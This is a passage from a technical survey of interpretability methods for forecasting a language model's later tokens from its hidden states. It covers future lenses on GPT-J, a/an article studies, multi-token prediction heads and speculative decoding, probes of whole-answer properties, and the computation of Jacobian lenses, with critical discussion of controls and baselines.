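|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% (0.9) | 27.5% (15.3) | 19.4% (14.4) | 14.7% (14.2) |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0% (0.8) | 29.2% (14.1) | 19.0% (13.2) | 15.8% (13.1) |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 97.0% (0.6) | 20.8% (8.8) | 30.0% (6.5) | 36.5% (5.7) |
| Transplant into a trained prompt | 97.0% (0.6) | 48.4% (4.5) | 43.7% (4.4) | 46.9% (3.9) |

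At N=1, the trained prompt was right more than twice as often as the bigram model, which scored 20.1%. The fixed prompt did no better than the bigram model at N=1, so someone who had tried only fixed prompts might have concluded that the hidden state contained no information about "York".

The trained prompt is slightly less accurate on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", than it is overall, even though the first token of such a name can nearly determine the rest. When the team scored these names separately, the prompt got 44%, 42% and 37% of them right at N=1, 2 and 3. This suggests that the forecasts don't work mainly for such names.

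Accuracy depended more on the type of token at which the state was read. At layer 14, when that token was a lowercase word with a leading space, the trained prompt forecast the N=1 token with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for the linear map to a later hidden state. When it was a capitalised piece without a leading space, the trained prompt scored 23.3% and both linear maps did slightly better. This reversal may be due to chance, because only about 24 test positions were of that type.

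Pal and colleagues also used the trained prompts to build a display in which each cell shows the four tokens forecast from one hidden state. For "Marty McFly from", the cells at "from" first show places such as Australia, then refer to a movie from around layer 6, and show "Back to the Future" at layer 25. The tokens in a cell don't always form a single phrase. At the end of "Marty", several layers give "GreenbergDonough" or "WalshDonough". "Donough" makes sense after "Mc", the first token in the last layer's cell, but not after "Greenberg", so the later tokens in a cell can be useful even when the first is wrong.

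### What the 48% figure measures

According to the paper's abstract, one hidden state can predict subsequent tokens with more than 48% accuracy. This figure is correct for the trained prompt at N=1 and its best layer. With 1,000 test positions, its margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and choosing the best of 28 layers may have raised it slightly. Two features of the design matter more than these possible errors.

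First, the filter described earlier kept only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, so 48% is likely too high for text in general. The filter also ensures that "New" can almost always be recovered from the state at "in", as the scores of 97–98% at N=0 show. A decoder can then extract "New" and predict what usually follows it, without using any information about "York" in the state. The bigram score of 20.1% is a rough estimate of how accurate this is. The better linear map scores 9 percentage points higher, which is the study's clearest evidence that the state holds something about "York" beyond "New" itself.

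The transplant methods also receive the earlier tokens. The trained prompt predicts "York" from the state at "in" together with "New", and at N=3 it has three of GPT-J's own tokens. As N grows from 1 to 3, the linear maps, which receive no tokens, lose about half their accuracy, while the fixed prompt improves from 20.8% to 36.5%. A hidden state can't contain more about a token simply because the token is further away, so the appended tokens must account for part of the improvement. They probably also explain why the fixed prompt has a lower surprisal than the linear maps at N=1 despite being right less often, since its wrong guesses tend to be words that could follow "New".

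The trained prompt's 48.4% therefore measures how well GPT-J can continue the text from one state and one token. The score is still informative, since "New" could also be followed by "Jersey" or "research", and something has to favour "York". But the state's contribution is the difference between this score and the same prompt's score with "New" and no useful state. The bigram model only partly replaces that control, because GPT-J with a trained prompt can probably predict more from "New" than a table of word counts can. The paper has no such baseline for N=2 and N=3, so 43.7% and 46.9% are hard to interpret.

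The trained prompt's accuracy at N=1 rises with GPT-J's confidence, from 26% in the lowest group to 95% in the highest, so Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the forecasts when the model is confident. This is sensible for predicting GPT-J's text, but it is weaker evidence about the hidden state, because a bigram model would often get the confident predictions right too, and the paper doesn't report the bigram baseline for each confidence group. In the lowest group, the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the bigram model was over all positions.

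The trained prompt worked best at layer 14, whereas accuracy at N=0 peaked at the last layer. The paper takes this to mean that the middle layers encode the later tokens. However, the method itself would cause some decline towards the last layer, because the position of "New" can draw on the transplanted state only through attention in the layers after the transplant. There are 14 such layers after layer 14, one after layer 27 and none after layer 28. The linear maps don't have this limitation, and they didn't work best at layer 14. Averaged over the token types in the paper, the map to a later hidden state had an accuracy of about 25% at layer 14, compared with 29.2% at its best layer.

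This limitation also provides a control. A state transplanted after the last layer can't affect the forecast of "York", so any accuracy there comes from the trained prompt and "New". Anyone repeating the experiment can subtract that accuracy from the accuracy at layer 14. *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the project page, provides the code, the dataset and the trained soft prompts.

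### Later tests on newer models

The original study covered only GPT-J and mostly English text. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) comes closest to repeating its first method on newer models. Ma and Rui had three models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, then trained linear maps to predict later generated tokens from the hidden states. They counted a forecast as correct if the token was among the map's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all three models. At eight tokens ahead (N=7), it was no better at any layer than a baseline that used only overall token frequency.

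This suggests that on ordinary text, a linear map stops being useful somewhere before N=7. The states may still contain a weak signal about the eighth token that the maps had too little data to find, since they were trained on only 1,000 passages and each has even more entries than the ones for GPT-J. The limit also depends on the text. When Ma and Rui gave the models rhyming couplets, where the first line constrains the end of the second, similar maps forecast the final word much better from about the same distance.

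*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a more negative result. It trained small neural networks to predict upcoming tokens from the hidden states at all layers and positions of the preceding text, and they clearly beat random guessing only for the next token. The paper argues that a linear map could do no better, since it is a special case of such a network. The best possible network would indeed do at least as well as any linear map, but training may not find that network, especially with so many inputs. The result is evidence against the idea that later tokens are easy to extract, but it doesn't refute the positive results from simpler maps.

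*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) ran the kind of control that the GPT-J study lacked. It tested two transplant methods, which insert hidden states from one model run into another and prompt the second run with a question about them. With Llama 3 and Ministral, neither method beat a baseline that answered the question without seeing any hidden state. The task was to answer questions about the content of the states, not to forecast text, and the scores were averaged over layers 1–15, which could hide a layer that did well. Still, the result shows that a fluent and correct readout from a transplant can come entirely from the model that generates it, rather than from the inserted state.

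Matching exact tokens is too strict a test for predictions further ahead, because a model can express the same content in many ways. *ParaScopes* (2025) decodes text from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a paragraph break, looking for information about the whole next paragraph. It compares the decoded text with the model's actual paragraph by similarity of meaning and by whether the subject, names and details match.

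An accurate forecast also doesn't show whether the model prepared the later word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no planning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) treats whether training shapes a hidden state to help with later predictions as a separate question.

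### Does the choice of "a" or "an" depend on a forecast?

English articles offer a case in which a model would benefit from forecasting. It has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the next word, but the right choice depends on that word's first sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, used a future lens to test whether the state that chooses the article already forecasts the word after it. (Allomorphs are alternative forms of the same element, such as "a" and "an".)

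In one of Kim and Lee's examples, "appears in Multiversity as a member", the model chooses "a" from its hidden state at "as", and "member" from its state at "a". They trained an affine map for each layer that, in this example, takes the state at "as" and estimates the last layer's state at "a". The model's own decoder then turns the estimate into a forecast of what follows "a". This is the linear method of Pal and colleagues at N=1, with two changes. The training loss is the KL divergence between the forecast and the model's later distribution, and the map's matrix W must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the hidden state but not stretch it. The orthogonality constraint makes the map easy to reverse, and it didn't reduce peak accuracy in late layers.

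They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it on pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia. For each model, they used 90,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing, with "a" and "an" equally common. They kept an example only if the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the next word. As a control, they trained maps the same way on randomly chosen words instead of articles, with the same filter. For instance, in "these sub-atomic particles", the map had to forecast "particles" from the state just before "atomic".

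In late layers, the word after the article was among the forecast's top five about 90% of the time in all three models, well above the control. The team repeated the test on a much larger model and in two other languages whose articles depend on the next word's sound:

| Model | Language | After an article | Random-word control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | English | 81.8% | 45.1% |
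| Lucie-7B-Instruct | French | 94.8% | 57.0% |
| Minerva-7B-instruct | Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% |

The control results also test the linear method on ordinary words in newer models. They show that a single state often allows a reasonable guess at N=1, although the top-five criterion and the double filter make the results look better than the 29.2% for GPT-J. The forecasts were most accurate at or near the last layer, which is another reason to doubt that information about later tokens is generally concentrated in the middle layers.

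The gap between the articles and the control shows that the word after an article is unusually easy to forecast, but not that the need to choose between "a" and "an" is the reason. An article carries little information about the topic, so the state before it may already favour "member" as the next content word. A random word such as "atomic" changes what can follow, and the map also has to account for that change. The word "the" would be a closer control because it is just as uninformative but has the same spelling whatever comes next. If forecasts of the word after "the" were equally accurate, the need to choose between "a" and "an" would not explain the accuracy.

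Kim and Lee kept only correct predictions, so their results describe how models behave when they get the article right but don't show how often they do. Hanna and Ameisen found that the two smallest Qwen-3 models they tested always chose "a" on their test sentences, even where "an" was correct.

The team changed the forecast to test whether it affects the article. They first trained a classifier to predict, from a word's token vector alone, whether the word begins with a vowel or consonant sound. They trained it on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. The classifier's direction d therefore tracks sound and not just the first letter.

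The next step uses the reversible map. Leaving out the bias, the amount of d in the forecast is

d · (W h) = (Wᵀ d) · h

so Wᵀd is the direction in the present hidden state that determines the sound of the forecast word. The team took 1,000 test examples in which the model chose "a" and 1,000 in which it chose "an". In each, they set the state's value along that direction to the average for the other article and let the model continue. At the best layers, this reversed 84–90% of the choices in the three small models. In the 70B model, the average was 86.1% at layer 78 of 80. In French and Italian, it was 74.9% and 66.3% at the last layer.

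These high numbers may have a simpler explanation. The word after "an" almost always starts with a vowel sound, so the map could predict that sound just by detecting that the model is about to write "an". In that case, Wᵀd would partly be the direction for "an" itself, and steering along it would reverse the article without involving any forecast. The depth of the effect fits this explanation. In the 70B model, the steering worked only in the final layers, later than the forecast became readable. In French and Italian, the reported reversals happened at the last layer, so no later layer could use a forecast to choose the article. A better test would be to steer at an earlier layer, along a direction with the part that directly favours "a" or "an" removed.

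The paper's other experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the map. The team created 500 artificial tokens by sampling vectors that resemble those of real words, varying only the amount of d in each. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and asked the models to translate it into English, starting from "I saw". The Chinese sentence gives no clue to the English article. When a token had the amount of d typical of words that start with a consonant sound, the models nearly always chose "a". With the amount typical of words that start with a vowel sound, they mostly chose "an". The models had never seen these tokens, so they can't have memorised the right article for each. The choice must depend on a property of a word the model has not yet written in English.

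But that word was in the prompt, so the models could look it up instead of forecasting it. For words that aren't in the prompt, the best support comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". When they switched off the parts of Qwen-3 models that represent the coming word, here "accountant", the models became less likely to choose "an". Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method doesn't identify the exact computation that leads from the forecast to the article.

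## Forecasting with trained prediction heads and whole-answer probes

On ordinary text, a linear forecast from one hidden state stops being informative within about eight tokens. To predict further ahead, some researchers have tried training models to predict several tokens at once. Others, instead of predicting exact tokens, predict a property of the whole answer, such as its length, before the model writes the first word.

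### Extra heads for later tokens

Multi-token prediction gives a language model one output head for each of the next few tokens. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, set out a design that later work has adapted. Most of the layers form a shared trunk f, which runs once. Each head gᵢ then applies one more transformer layer to the trunk's output, and all heads use the same unembedding:

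P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁…xₜ) = softmax(gᵢ(f(x₁…xₜ)) W_U)

Head 1 predicts the next token (N=0), head 2 the one after it (N=1), and so on. The loss adds up the surprise of all n heads at every position:

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log P(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁…xₜ)

With n = 1, this is the ordinary training loss. In the Madison Square Garden example, the loss at "in" with n = 3 depends on the probabilities of "New", "York" and "City".

Each head picks its token without access to the other heads' picks. Suppose a text continues with "Los Angeles" 35% of the time, "New York" 25%, "New Jersey" 25% and something else 15%. The most likely first token is "New", at 50%, and the most likely second token is "Angeles", at 35%. Two heads that predicted these probabilities perfectly would therefore draft "New Angeles".

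An ordinary model also implies a forecast for the second token. One can append each possible next token y in turn, run the model again, and average the predictions:

P(xₜ₊₂ | x₁…xₜ) = Σ_y P(y | x₁…xₜ) P(xₜ₊₂ | x₁…xₜ, y)

Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, call this marginalisation and limit it to the tokens that make up the top 99% of the probability. Marginalisation takes too much compute for everyday use, but it provides a standard for judging trained heads.

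### How the main model checks a draft

Developers use the extra heads mainly to generate text faster, through a procedure called speculative decoding:

1. The main head supplies "New", and the extra heads draft "York" and "City".
2. The program appends all three tokens and runs the model once. Because the model makes a prediction at every position, this run shows what it would write after "New" and after "New York".
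3. The program compares the drafts with these predictions from left to right. It keeps every draft up to the first mismatch and puts the model's own token there.

With greedy decoding, the result is exactly the text the model would have written alone, so bad drafts cost only time. A draft survives only if it matches the model's own output. Acceptance therefore measures top-1 agreement on text the model generates itself, with the extra condition that all earlier drafts in the step were right. If Aⱼ is the probability that the first j drafts are all right, the average number of tokens per step is

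1 + A₁ + A₂ + … + A_k

where the 1 stands for the token that needs no draft.

If the model samples its tokens, the usual rule accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the model's probability for that token and q is the head's. The average acceptance rate is then Σ min(p, q) over all tokens, the overlap between the two distributions. For example, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% and the head gives them 50% each, the acceptance rate averages 80%.

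"Acceptance rate" can mean the share of drafted tokens that are accepted or the number of tokens produced per step. Gloeckle and colleagues report that a model with four heads had an average of 2.5 of its 3 drafted tokens accepted on code, which is a rate of 83% or 3.5 tokens per step. The rate also depends on how a system organises its drafts. Some systems check several candidates for each position at once, so their rate is closer to a measure of how often the right token is among the head's top few.

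### What a frozen model can be made to forecast

Prediction heads trained on a frozen model come closest to a lens, because the model's original weights stay the same. Mehra and colleagues trained such heads on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using German-to-English translation. They scored the last 20 tokens of each of 50 test sentences. In the largest model, the head's top five predictions included the true second token 60.7% of the time, compared with 77.7% for marginalisation. The comparison slightly favours marginalisation, because they fine-tuned the model on translation for that method. But the fine-tuned model's next-token score was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so fine-tuning probably explains little of the 17-point gap.

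Their explanation is that the model specialises in predicting the next token before its last layer and has probably discarded what the second head needs. As evidence, they show that in large models, readouts from intermediate layers come close to the final output early. This is weak evidence, since a hidden state can resemble the final output and still carry other information. Marginalisation also runs the model again with the next token in place, so it can use computation that hadn't yet happened at the position the head reads, and the model need not have discarded anything.

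Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, extracted much longer forecasts from an 8-billion-parameter chat model, Tulu 3, without changing its weights. They append up to eight mask tokens to the text and train the model to fill them with the tokens that come after the next one. The training adjusts only small added matrices A and B, known as LoRA adapters, and a small output network. Each adapted part of a layer computes

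y = Wx + I(t) A B x

where W is the original matrix and I(t) is 1 at a mask and 0 everywhere else. The model's ordinary next-token predictions therefore stay exactly the same. The output network combines the state at each mask with the token just before it, which helps to avoid drafts like "New Angeles".

Samragh and colleagues report tokens per step for one to eight masks. The increase from each extra mask gives a rough estimate of how often all drafts up to that distance are right (rough because each number of masks had its own run):

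| Benchmark | Tokens per step, 8 masks | Right up to N=1 | Up to N=2 | Up to N=4 | Up to N=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 5.35 | 86% | 77% | 57% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.22 | 84% | 74% | 54% | 27% |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 2.52 | 61% | 36% | 13% | 3% |
| PopQA (facts) | 1.91 | 48% | 21% | 5% | 0% |
| Average of 13 benchmarks | 3.17 | 67% | 47% | 21% | 7% |

*L-MTP* (2025) uses the term "attenuation" for the fall in a token's predicted probability with distance. In this table, much of the decline comes from multiplying the chances that each successive draft is right. Once all earlier drafts are right, the next one is right about 85% of the time at most distances on school mathematics, and about 60% on chat. The subject therefore matters more than the distance, and an average over all tasks is a poor guide to any one of them.

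The number of tokens per step also depends on where the masks are placed. In the simplest version, masks appear only at the end of the text, so after one wrong draft the next step has no drafts to check. Samragh and colleagues also placed masks after every draft, which kept new drafts available. This raised the number of tokens per step with the same trained model.

The 67% at N=1 isn't directly comparable to the 48.4% that Pal and colleagues got from GPT-J, because a mask can use the whole context at every layer, while their decoder used a single hidden state.

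Even adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, gave a reasonable speedup, and Samragh and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contained a lot of information about future tokens. Such small adapters can't store much about language, so most of the information must come from the model. But every mask also adds a position at which all the layers run, so the model may compute "York" there without any trace of it in the hidden state at "in".

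Their example without any training is less impressive. They gave a pretrained model "what is two plus two?" followed by placeholders, and the tokens of "two plus two equals four" appeared among the top 200, but three of those five words are already in the question. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) demonstrates a more practical use, drafting tokens by adding masks to frozen Llama 3 models without any training.

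### What joint training changes

If the trunk trains together with the heads, the loss on later tokens changes the hidden states. A high acceptance rate is then evidence about the new model, but may be little evidence about one trained in the ordinary way. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models from scratch with this loss and found the heads much more accurate than heads added to a finished model by fine-tuning.

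They offer a tentative account of what changes. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it, H the entropy, and I(X;Y) the information the two tokens share. The ordinary loss aims at H(X), and the two-token loss at H(X) + H(Y):

H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y)

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

The last term, H(Y|X), can be set aside because it appears again at the next position. The two-token loss then counts twice the information that the two tokens share, so training puts more weight on whatever in the next token matters for the one after it. With the new loss, the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on another coding benchmark than a comparable next-token model. Small models did worse with the new loss.

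Mehra and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an already trained model. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter trunk along with the heads, the top-five score for the second token rose from 60.7% to between 64.5% and 66.7%, depending on the training recipe, but the next-token score fell from 85.6% to between 82.8% and 83.9%. The best recipe still scored well below marginalisation.

In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) measured how far joint training extends the forecasts. Their method adds a small head that reads the last hidden state and predicts the model's own middle-layer states at up to four later positions. The head's errors also update the trunk during training, and the finished model runs without the head. They pretrained separate models of about 1.5 billion parameters with this method, with an ordinary loss, and with several rival methods. They then froze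 every model and trained the same kind of linear probe on each to predict tokens from N=0 to N=19, so differences in probe accuracy reflect what each training method had put into the hidden states.

All the multi-token methods made later tokens easier to predict than ordinary training did, but often made the next token harder to predict. A version of Gloeckle and colleagues' method with linear heads had the largest gains from N=1 to N=4, but from N=11 it was worse than the ordinary model. LightMTP's gains were smaller at short distances. Its main version matched the ordinary model's perplexity per byte of 1.683, compared with 1.712 for Gloeckle and colleagues' standard heads and 1.762 for a method taken from DeepSeek-V3. The last figure may understate how well the original DeepSeek method works, because Czinczoll and colleagues used three extra prediction modules instead of one and gave the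 modules' loss a higher weight.

Joint training also changed what the models wrote. In a game where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, the ordinary model solved 46.4% of problems with new targets. LightMTP solved up to 56.7%, and the model with linear heads solved up to 58.9%. The target also remained reachable after each equation more often than with the ordinary model.

Readers can't tell from a method's name whether its trunk was frozen. According to *AdaMTP* (2026), developers commonly attach heads to a pretrained model and then fine-tune. Comparing the next-token probabilities before and after training is a simple check. If they differ, the trunk or its main output has changed, and the forecasts may not describe the original model.

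### Predicting a property of the whole answer

A user may care less about the eighth token than about whether the answer will be long or wrong. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict such properties from the hidden state that produces the first token of the answer. They chose six properties that this first token doesn't give away:

| Property of the answer | Source of the prompts | Score by chance |
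|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | correlation of 0 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | correlation of 0 |
| Which animal a story introduces | TinyStories, ROCStories | 25% |
| Option chosen after an explanation | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | 20% |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | 50% |
| Whether the verdict on a claim is correct | CREAK, FEVER | 50% |

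The researchers tested four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and the base model behind each. Each model answered with greedy decoding, and the researchers labelled the answers. They trained the probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, on 60% of the data and kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They also searched for the best combination of layer and network size.

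Predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in chat models and more weakly in base models. The probes predicted the other four properties better than chance in both kinds of model. Probes trained on one source of prompts also worked on the other, but less accurately. Middle layers worked best for length and steps, and later layers for the animal and the chosen option. For correctness, almost any layer after the first few worked about equally well. Within a model family, larger models allowed better predictions of length and of the animal.

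Probes can easily beat chance here, because the prompt alone contains a good deal of information about an answer's length or difficulty. Dong and colleagues describe their finding as planning, but they leave open whether the models use the information that the probes found.

The researchers also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. Base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, and chat models' estimates were only slightly better, far below the probes' predictions. The researchers infer that models encode more about their answers than they can report. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the probes and models were tested. The probes learned from many examples labeled with the correct length, while the chat models were given none. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, and the researchers compared the estimates with the lengths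 of answers to the original prompt.

### The final answer before the written reasoning

Three of the six properties depend on what the model writes after an explanation. For CommonsenseQA, the prompt tells chat models to explain in one short sentence and then choose an option. The probe predicts the choice from the hidden state before that sentence begins, and does better than the 20% expected by chance. For the medical questions in MedMCQA, the model writes an analysis before choosing an option, and the probe predicts whether that option will be correct.

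These forecasts may work partly because the explanations contribute so little to the answers. One question is "Sammy wanted to go to where the people were. Where might he go?", and the right option is "populated areas". A model can compute the answer while it reads the question, and a sentence of explanation is unlikely to change it. The results are therefore weak evidence about a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens and may try several approaches.

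A probe could also succeed by detecting the correct option rather than the one the model will choose. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a probe that always found the correct option would score 80% without any information about the model's mistakes. The informative cases are the questions the model gets wrong and those where it would choose differently without the explanation.

Dong and colleagues also tested two forecasts throughout the answer, one of the animal in a story and one of whether a medical answer would be correct. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then attends to local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. But they trained the probes only on the state at the end of the prompt and applied them unchanged to later positions. If the model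 stores the same information differently in the middle of an answer, these probes would miss it. Training a new probe at each position would show whether the information itself declines.

### Forecasting the next reasoning step as a vector

Between single tokens and whole answers lies the next step of a solution. Yuan, whose work on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came up earlier as a warning about comparing hidden states, puts a marker between the steps of a mathematical solution and records the last layer's hidden state zₖ at each marker. The forecast for m steps ahead continues in a straight line:

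ẑₖ₊ₘ = zₖ + m(zₖ − zₖ₋₁)

The table adds forecasts two and three steps ahead to the one-step results given earlier, all from 200 solutions. A forecast counts as nearest to the correct step if no other recorded state is closer to the forecast, excluding the two states used to make it. The trained model is the one whose extra training encouraged straight paths.

| Steps ahead | Frozen model: nearest to correct step | Frozen model: same top token | Trained model: nearest to correct step | Trained model: same top token |
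|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 19.1% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 10.1% | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 8.3% | 47.5% | 34.1% |

The frozen model's 70.2% measures how often the straight-line forecast was nearer to the true state than to any of the other states, which doesn't require it to be close. One step ahead, its average squared error was 0.955 of the true state's squared length. A forecast of all zeros would score exactly 1, so the straight line was hardly better. With errors this large, the decoded tokens were, unsurprisingly, usually wrong.

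The trained model shows the opposite mismatch at two steps ahead, where the top token is right more often than the step. This is possibly because many steps begin with the same few words, so a forecast of the wrong step can still decode to the right token. The straightness of a solution's path was also no better than chance at predicting whether its steps were correct.

Closeness can still be useful in training. Samragh and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the state at a mask and the state the model later computes when it predicts the same token normally. Adding this penalty to the usual token loss increased the number of drafted tokens the model accepted, an improvement that the distance between vectors would not have shown.

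## Computing a Jacobian lens and comparing it with the others

Tuned lenses and prediction heads are trained on a model's output, so their training does little to make them show intermediate results that the model doesn't write out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead built a lens by measuring how small changes to a hidden state change the model's final hidden states, and averaging the measurements over many texts.

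### What a Jacobian is

A Jacobian is a table of slopes for a function with several inputs and outputs. Each slope tells us how fast one output changes when we change one input slightly. Suppose the layers after layer l turn a hidden state (x, y) into the final state (x + y², 3y). The slopes are:

| | Per unit change in x | Per unit change in y |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 2y |
| Second output | 0 | 3 |

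A Jacobian depends on the hidden state at which we measure it. At (1, 2), the top-right slope is 4, so raising y by 0.01 raises the first output by about 0.04. At (1, −2), the slope is −4, so the same increase in y lowers the first output by about 0.04.

In a language model, the inputs are the entries of the hidden state at layer l and position t, and the outputs are the entries of the final hidden state at position t′:

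∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

For hidden states with 4,096 entries, this table has about 16.8 million slopes. Position t′ can be t or any later position, because attention only carries information forward.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) alters the gradient computation in models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 so that the Jacobian for one input almost exactly reproduces the model's prediction for that input. But that Jacobian applies only to its own input, and a lens needs one map that works for every text.

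### Averaging over contexts

Gurnee and colleagues get a fixed map by averaging:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)]

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix and decodes the result as usual:

JacobianLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Jₗhₗ)

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, Jₗhₗ equals hₗ, and the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. The tuned lens replaces Jₗ with a trained matrix Aₗ and adds a bias vector.

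An invented example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose we nudge a hidden state along some direction in two contexts and record how much the scores of two words change:

| Context | Change in "spider" | Change in "8" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's legs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A question about what the animal spins | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A lens built from the first context alone would rank "8" above "spider" for this direction, because the model uses the concept to count legs in that context. In the second context, the same direction makes "8" less likely. The effect on "spider" is positive in both contexts, so it remains after averaging, and the lens shows "spider".

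Averaging only removes effects that differ between contexts. If texts about spiders nearly always went on to mention webs, the spider direction would also make "web" more likely on average, and the lens might show both "spider" and "web". A word in the readout can therefore name something the model associates with a concept rather than the concept itself.

The slopes describe small changes, but the lens multiplies them by the entire hidden state. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, for example, and 6 × 3 is 18, but the function's value is 9. We therefore shouldn't expect Jₗhₗ to be a good estimate of the final hidden state. The slopes also miss anything the later layers add regardless of the hidden state, because a constant has a slope of zero. The tuned lens can make up for such constants with its bias vector, but the Jacobian lens has none. The Jacobian lens's ranking of tokens may be informative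 even where its probabilities are poor forecasts.

### Computing the matrix

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, gives the slopes without any need to nudge the hidden states one entry at a time. The published procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry of the final hidden state, add up its values over all positions, and backpropagate from that sum. This gives its slopes with respect to every hidden state at every layer.
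3. Average those slopes over positions. The result is one row of the matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat for the other entries of the final hidden state, then average the matrices over prompts.

Step 2 sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If all prompts have the same length, summing only multiplies the matrix by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the final normalisation removes.

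Computing the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry in the hidden state, and each pass covers all layers. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, 1,000 prompts require about 4.1 million passes and 10 prompts about 41,000, although many can run at once. Once the matrices exist, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a model during generation adds almost no overhead if one tracks only a small dictionary of words.

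Many users won't have to compute the matrices themselves, because *jacobian lens* provides ready-made lenses for open models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also announced open code and an interactive demonstration on the website Neuronpedia. Anyone who writes their own version can copy two checks from *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner. One is to replace the matrix with the identity and confirm that the output matches the logit lens exactly. The other is to nudge a hidden state, run the model, and compare the actual change with the computed slopes. The largest relative error in the post was less than one part in a million.

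### Variants of the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time:

- **Target layer.** The slopes can lead to the last layer's hidden state or the second-to-last layer's. The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the second-to-last, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout.
- **Present position only.** This variant keeps only the effect at t′ = t and blocks attention between positions, so it is the closest to the logit lens.
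- **Later positions only.** This variant keeps only the effects at t′ > t, which come entirely from what attention carries forward.
- **Frozen attention.** Normally, a change to a hidden state can also change which positions the model attends to. This variant holds the attention weights fixed, so the change can affect only the content that attention moves.
- **Averaging.** A few positions or prompts can have extremely large slopes. One can take medians instead of means, or leave out the outliers.

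The results were fairly consistent across these choices. Using the second-to-last layer with means recovered slightly more intermediates, and freezing attention could make the lens's directions more influential in interventions on the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, interprets the same experiments differently in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He points out that the variants restricted to the present position recovered intermediates only slightly better than the logit lens, and concludes that most of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from including later positions. This makes sense if a model often stores a concept well before it might say it. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball"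 is an unlikely next word but a likely later one. Nanda adds that, according to the Anthropic team, the present-position variant still gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers, which the benchmark doesn't capture well.

The number of prompts mattered surprisingly little. With only 10, the Jacobian lens recovered more intermediates in Sonnet 4.5 than the logit lens or the tuned lens, and using up to 1,000 brought modest further gains. Nanda describes a lens computed from even one prompt as fairly respectable. In the example above, one prompt provides many contexts, because its 128 tokens contain 8,256 pairs of an earlier (or equal) and a later position, and the recipe averages over all of them.

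### Swapping one concept for another

The lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden state. If u is the token's vector in the unembedding, its score before normalisation is

u · (Jₗh) = (Jₗᵀu) · h

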